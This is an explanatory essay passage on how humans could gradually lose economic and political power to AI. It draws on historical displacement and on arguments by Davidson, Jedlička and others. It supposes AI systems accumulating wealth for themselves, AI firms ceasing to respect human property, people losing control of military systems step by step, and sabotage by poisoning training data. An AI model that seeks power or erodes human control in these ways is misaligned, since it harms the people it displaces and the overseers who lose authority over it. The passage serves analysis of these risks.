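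This plan is weak because people's bargaining power would not last. The British kept giving presents to the Great Lakes nations while they needed them as allies, then abandoned them after 1815. AI firms might likewise respect human property while they rented factories from people, then stop once they had built enough of their own. The plan also creates the danger that Davidson considers avoidable, because it would let AI systems accumulate wealth for themselves. He would want a human to be the final owner of any company run by AI systems, at least until there was strong evidence that those systems were deeply aligned.

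### What people have at the start

Most displaced groups began with little power. Hand-loom weavers could not vote, and sharecroppers owned almost no land. In democracies, the people AI might replace elect the government and write the laws, and some of them own the companies involved, so they could act before their work loses its value. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that legislatures should tax the use of AI in advance, while governments still have reason to serve their citizens. However, a later government could keep collecting the tax and spend the money on something else.

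AI could also make compensation cheap. If the economy grew tenfold, 5% of its output would equal half of everything it produces today. But cost has often not been the main obstacle. Britain compensated slave owners at great expense and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could easily have afforded better clinics. Even in a much richer economy, those who control the wealth would still have to choose to share it or face pressure to do so.

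The most unusual advantage is that people design their replacements. Developers try to decide what AI systems want, whereas landowners could not shape what factory owners wanted. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. He also expects AI systems to help improve alignment. If they were mostly trustworthy, millions of them could work on the remaining faults, which would make a long period of slight misalignment less likely.

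However, a system can serve its owner faithfully and still harm everyone else. For example, a general could use a perfectly obedient robot army against the rest of the population. Obedient AI systems help people in general only if many of them have a say in whose wishes the systems follow.

### Speed and warning

Tractors took about four decades to replace American farm horses, and power looms took at least two to ruin the hand-loom trade. That gave many young people time to choose other work. Even a "gradual" replacement by AI may be much faster. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of five to ten years and thinks people might lose the ability to regain control sooner than that. Courts, schools and legislatures rarely adapt that quickly. But a sudden loss is easier to notice and to blame on someone, so it might provoke more resistance than a slow decline.

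Davidson thinks there would be time to respond, because people would understand the problem better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so serious conflict over AI might begin before the technology can do most jobs. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for giving such resistance too little weight. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Early warning is valuable because it lets people act while they still have work to withhold, as the writers did. Jedlička also cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters, but concedes that their direct gains were often short-lived.

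Some losses might give little warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that people could lose control of military systems in steps too small to notice until they had already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society with rapid growth, less crime and better public services, whose citizens have less and less influence on the government. Economic statistics would show only success. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, but nobody yet knows what level should cause alarm.

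Jedlička points to resistance that has already begun, including hunger strikes, union bargaining over AI, and attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. He thinks these protests are too small to stop the spread of AI but could grow if they combined with other grievances, such as surveillance or censorship. These protests respond to threats that people can easily name, such as lost jobs or dangerous new systems, so they do not show that people would notice a slow loss of political influence.
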